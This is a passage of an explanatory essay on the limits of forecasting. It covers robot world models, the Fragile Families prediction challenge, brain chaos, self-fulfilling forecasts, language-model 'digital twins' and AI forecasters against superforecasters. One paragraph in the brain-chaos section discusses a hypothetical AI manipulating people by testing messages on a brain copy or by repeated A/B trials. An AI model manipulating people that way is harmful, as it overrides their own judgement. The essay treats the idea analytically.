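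This result is encouraging for rollouts of up to 40 seconds, but it is a limited test of ranking policies. The comparison used two policies and five tasks, and if that means ten pairs of success rates, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. Some of the correlation may also come from differences in task difficulty. A model that captured only that pouring beans is harder than stacking bowls would get a fairly good correlation even if it couldn't predict which policy pours better.

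Jain and colleagues also made the model's task easier by replaying actions recorded on the real robot. A policy running inside the model would respond to the generated images, so an early error in the images could change its later actions. Ma and colleagues' benchmark runs policies this way and compares the outcomes with matched trials on real robots. They found that how faithfully a model followed the robot's actions over a long rollout mattered more than how realistic its images were. Their company, GigaAI, built both the benchmark and the model they report as the best on it.

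A harder test is to train a policy inside a world model and then see how it does outside. Jain and colleagues did this with WEAVER and report a 38% improvement in success on the real robot without any further real practice. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, compared seven world models, using an ordinary physics simulator in place of reality:

| Where the policy practised | Ringing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
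|---|---|---|
| No practice after copying experts | 44% | 55% |
| Worst of seven world models | 53% | 56% |
| Best of seven world models | 75% | 71% |
| The physics simulator itself | 87% | 79% |

These figures are for the main method of rewarding the policy. Every model helped, but the gains are probably overstated, because the team picked the best version of each policy using the same test attempts it reported. The seven models ranked similarly under all three ways of giving rewards, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. These correlations don't measure how closely the models match reality.

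Results on a real robot were much worse. Jin and colleagues used six models either to plan actions or to generate training data for two tasks, pouring water and wiping a table. Success rates ranged from 0 to 50%, and in 14 of the 24 combinations the robot never succeeded in ten attempts. A model's performance in the simulator was a poor predictor of its performance on the robot, but this may be partly because the simulated tasks were different.

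Their planners use a separate network, the action decoder, to turn predicted images into movements. On the bottle task in the simulator, the decoder succeeded 32% of the time without any view of the future and 66% of the time when the team gave it the true future images. Perfect predictions could therefore have about doubled its success rate, but about a third of the attempts would still have failed.

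## Forecasting people, lives and world events

Robots that push cups around a table plan only seconds ahead, and the cups don't react to forecasts. A plan that runs for months or years usually depends on what people do, for example whether a supplier delivers, a patient keeps taking her medicine or a parliament passes a law. Researchers have measured how well anyone can predict individual lives, people's answers to questions, and world events, and the results differ greatly among the three.

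### Predicting how a child's life will turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams received data on 4,242 families, each with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Interviewers had followed the families from the birth until the child was nine and collected 12,942 variables on each, including the parents' relationship and income, the child's test scores and the teacher's opinions.

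The teams had to predict six facts about each family when the child was 15. They saw the true answers for half of the families and could use any method they liked. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose answers they had kept back:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving every family the average scores 0. The best results were:

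| Outcome when the child was 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Family's material hardship | about 0.2 |
| Child's school grades | about 0.2 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | about 0.05 |
| Eviction from the home | about 0.05 |
| Main caregiver laid off | about 0.05 |
| Main caregiver in job training | about 0.05 |

With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

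A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted (or something close to it) when the child was nine. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so a cleverer method would probably not have helped much with the same data.

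A model that predicts a rare event can be useful even if its R² is low. Suppose 6% of families face eviction, and a model picks out a tenth of families whose risk is 22%, while the risk for the rest is about 4%. Its R² is only 0.05, but a charity with limited money could use it to find families with about five times the risk of the others. The same model is nearly useless to a planner that needs to know whether one particular family will still be at its address.

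### Where the errors came from

Sara McLanahan, a sociologist and one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, choosing many whose child had done much better or worse at school than the winning model predicted.

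They split the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people with identical values on every measured variable. No method can remove it without new variables. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people. Better methods or more cases can reduce it.

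Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last measurement. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of high school. Charles, a boy in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and for that one term he did his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games instead.

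Other causes were present earlier but missing from the data. No survey question covered the elderly neighbour who got one girl, Lola, ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The lowest answer to a question about closeness to one's mother was "not very close", which was too mild for a girl whose mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

The interviews did not reveal a small set of extra variables that would have greatly improved the predictions, which somewhat supports luck as an explanation. But people can nearly always find a reason for a bad year once they know it was bad, and the family knew the child's grades, even though the lead interviewer didn't. The 40 life stories also can't show how much of the error was irreducible.

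Collecting more variables reduces the error caused by missing information, but it can increase the error caused by having too few examples to learn from. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model with just 1,000 variables and their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters, and the teams had 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low predictability for most such tasks that use surveys, except when the forecast covers a very short time or when the outcome's past value is a good guide to its next one.

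They also point out that group averages can be easy to estimate even when individuals vary widely. A school district can plan how many teachers it needs without knowing which pupils will struggle. Someone who keeps watching a situation can often manage without a long-range forecast. Charles's mother, for example, noticed what had happened and told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered.

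### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that a planner couldn't predict a person for long even by scanning and simulating their brain instead of relying on surveys, which are a crude measure. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and sensory networks can all behave chaotically under some conditions, and the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that, for any behaviour that depends on this chaos, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second.

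That confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. If the starting error is a millionth of the largest tolerable one, the pinball formula gives a forecast that lasts about 14 Lyapunov times, or seven seconds if the Lyapunov time is half a second. The correction makes no practical difference to a planner predicting what someone will do next month.

A more important question is how much of a person's behaviour depends on the chaos. The evidence for chaos is clearest in small groups of neurons. Recordings of electrical activity across the whole brain are also unpredictable, but researchers usually can't tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. Much of what people do is stable. A commuter may think about something different every morning and still catch the 8:15, because her habits, alarm clock and employer correct small deviations.

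AI Impacts accepts that people are partly predictable, for three reasons. Some relevant parts of the brain may not behave chaotically. Where the brain does behave chaotically, the statistics may still be stable, so a forecaster could give the odds of each response. And people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, because their brains are built alike. But the statistics could also change chaotically, which would make even the odds unpredictable, and nobody has established how often that happens.

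The argument bears on the fear that a very capable AI could manipulate anyone. One imagined method is to copy a person's brain, try thousands of messages on the copy, and send the one that works. If the copy soon stops matching the person, this method fails for anything but the most immediate reaction. But chaos gives little protection against a manipulator who can try repeatedly and only needs better odds. Such a manipulator doesn't have to predict what any one person will say. Advertisers, for example, send two versions of a message to large groups and keep the one that more people respond to, without modeling anyone's brain.

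### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People also differ from pinballs in that they can hear a forecast and act on it. Suppose 8,000 drivers would normally take the motorway out of a city on Friday afternoon. A traffic service publishes how many cars it expects, and for every two cars in the forecast, one driver decides to take another road. If x is the forecast and y is the number of cars that turn up,

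y = 8,000 − 0.5x

If the service publishes no forecast, 8,000 cars turn up. If it publishes a forecast of 8,000, only 4,000 turn up, and if it publishes 4,000, 6,000 turn up. But if it publishes 5,333, about 5,333 turn up and the forecast is correct.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a forecast that comes true even after people react to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. The outcome has to stay within fixed limits, and people's reaction has to be continuous, so that a slightly different forecast leads to only a slightly different outcome. If there is one quantity to predict, the outcome can't fall below the lowest possible forecast or rise above the highest, so the forecast and outcome must be equal somewhere in that range. For several quantities, the same conclusion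 follows from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

The proof fails if the reaction jumps at some forecast value. Suppose a navigation app sends 6,000 of the 8,000 drivers elsewhere whenever the forecast is above 5,000. Then 8,000 cars arrive if the forecast is 5,000 or lower, and 2,000 arrive if it is higher, so no published number can be right. The yes-or-no question that no predictor can answer correctly has the same problem, because there is no answer halfway between yes and no.

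Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster still has to find it. In the first example, trial and error is enough. A service that publishes last week's count each Friday will get 8,000, 4,000, 6,000, 5,000, 5,500 and so on, approaching 5,333. But suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that y = 8,000 − 1.5x, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of 3,200 would come true, but if the service publishes last week's count, the number of cars will swing between 8,000 and zero. To find 3,200, the service has to know how strongly drivers react, and that changes as they learn whether to trust the forecast.

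There can also be several fixed points. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, while an announcement that the bank is sound may keep it open. Either forecast would come true, so the forecaster chooses the outcome by choosing which one to publish. A planner in this position has to count its announcements among its actions.

Keeping a forecast secret helps only until the forecaster acts on it. A fund that expects a share price to rise will buy the share and push the price up. AI Impacts describes markets as anti-inductive, because traders look for patterns and change them by trading on them. This may happen faster as forecasting software improves. In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of a company that sells AI forecasts told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are normally the quickest to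 buy them.

### Simulating people with language models

A language model can imitate a person without simulating any neurons. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The team then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer questions as the interviewee would.

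On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulated people chose the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result of 85%. Models given only a person's demographic details reached about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy. The simulated people were less accurate than on the survey when they played economic games, in which players decide how to share or risk money.

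The team also repeated five published experiments with both the real participants and the simulated people. The original findings held up in the same four experiments for both groups, with effects of very similar size. Five experiments are too few to prove much, but they suggest that average reactions are easier to simulate than individual ones.

Later results for individuals were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulated versions of survey participants from detailed personal data, then compared their answers with the real participants' answers in 19 new studies. The simulations were right about 75% of the time, but their answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. Compared with using demographic details alone, the detailed personal data improved the correlation but not the accuracy.

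The two figures differ so much because a model can be accurate without distinguishing between individuals. If 80% of people would buy a certain product, a model that predicts "buy" for everybody is right 80% of the time. The average may be enough for a company deciding whether to launch the product, but a negotiator planning for one particular opponent needs to know how that person differs from others, and the simulations currently capture such differences poorly.

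All these tests concern answers given in a survey or a short game. They don't show that a model could simulate a month of someone's real life, where events like those that upset the Fragile Families predictions would also matter.

### Forecasting events without simulating them

The people who are best at predicting world events don't simulate the world in any detail. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate participants in their forecasting tournaments *superforecasters*. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether investigators would find the poison polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. As *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) retells the case, Flack first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, including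 poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian rivals and contamination after death, and judged how likely each was. He needed a few relevant facts and some rough probabilities, but didn't need to model anybody's brain.

AI forecasting systems work in much the same way. A system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. These systems can also read far more than a person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, mentions an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster now thinks human judgement often fills in for analysis that people don't have time to do.

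ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated records of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Its market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

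(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Giving 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

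### How solid is the claim of parity?

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from them to newer questions, and acknowledges that this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

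Its other criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices. For market questions, the benchmark supplies the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None reliably beat the market price, and 442 did worse. But the superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either, so parity on these questions may mainly mean that the best people and the best machines both make forecasts close to the market price. A copied price is still a useful forecast for a planner, as long as there is a market on the relevant question.

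Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides more recent human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, lists others about the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent crude oil. All of them had answers by September, so forecasters were predicting months ahead at most. Telling the Future says such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

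Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where 0 means a tie and negative numbers mean that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
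| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The professionals' lead had almost vanished by summer 2026, though four of the ten still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would pass its professionals by mid-2027. Both sets of results show that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but not which group is slightly ahead.

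### The questions a planner asks

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a given action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this kind of conditional forecasting as the main unproven area. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins the next election. Researchers there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

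Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a central bank usually cuts interest rates when it sees a recession coming. Recessions will then be more common after cuts than at other times, so the correct forecast after a cut will be a high chance of recession, even though each cut may make a recession less likely. To decide whether to cut, the bank needs to know the causal effect of a cut, which it can't read directly from what followed past cuts.

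Causal forecasts are also hard to score. If a central bank cuts rates, nobody finds out what would have happened if it hadn't. Researchers can address this by running experiments, but a planner considering a war or a new currency has no experiment to rely on.

### Does more intelligence help at long range?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that extra intelligence matters less the further ahead a goal is. They reasoned that a more intelligent agent can use detailed predictions over short periods, but that everyone relies on rules of thumb over long ones, so people advised by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. As evidence, they cited Swedish data showing that doctors, judges and economists have higher average cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work has a longer time horizon.

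The Swedish data are weak evidence because, as AI Impacts notes, companies that also need charisma in a chief executive will accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange, however useful intelligence is. AI Impacts also argues that finding good rules of thumb takes intelligence. On this view, chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence but doesn't eliminate it, so it doesn't follow that humans could keep up with AI.

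In the revised version of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala takes the opposite side. He agrees that prediction has limits but says there is no evidence that people are close to them. This is also the main reply to the claim that pinball shows a low ceiling on skill. His best evidence comes from Tetlock's tournaments, where superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary participants predicted events much closer in time. Sotala's 2016 preprint gives the ordinary participants' range as 100 days, while Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, gives it as 60. Either way, skill at least tripled the useful range. Many superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably hadn't considered far more factors than everyone else.

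This shows that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit, but not how far superforecasters are from it, and 300 days is short for a far-reaching plan. The results for longer periods are much worse. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected experts' predictions of political and economic events and found that they were no better at long range than attentive newspaper readers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task is impossible. They asked how anyone could have forecast the twentieth century, given that Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been conceived female.

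Sotala replies that a task can be impossible for one forecaster and not for another. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory and instruments. He suggests that individual behaviour may become predictable next, because software can already judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly better than their friends can. But that software measures what someone is like now. The Fragile Families teams had thousands of facts about each child and still couldn't predict much about the child's life six years later.

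A planner can avoid part of the problem by forecasting again after each surprise. Tetlock and Gardner had no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. But superforecasters are good at answering the kinds of questions that arose after the attacks, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Forecasting again doesn't help with a decision that has to be right for decades, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

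Practice may also improve long forecasts less than short ones. People get good at predicting when they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. AI developers can speed this up by giving a system only the information available at some past date and scoring its answers against what followed. But *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that later information often leaks into such tests, because language models were trained on text about the events. Developers can avoid the leak by testing forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, but they would have to wait a month to score a one-month forecast and until the 2040s to score a 20-year one.
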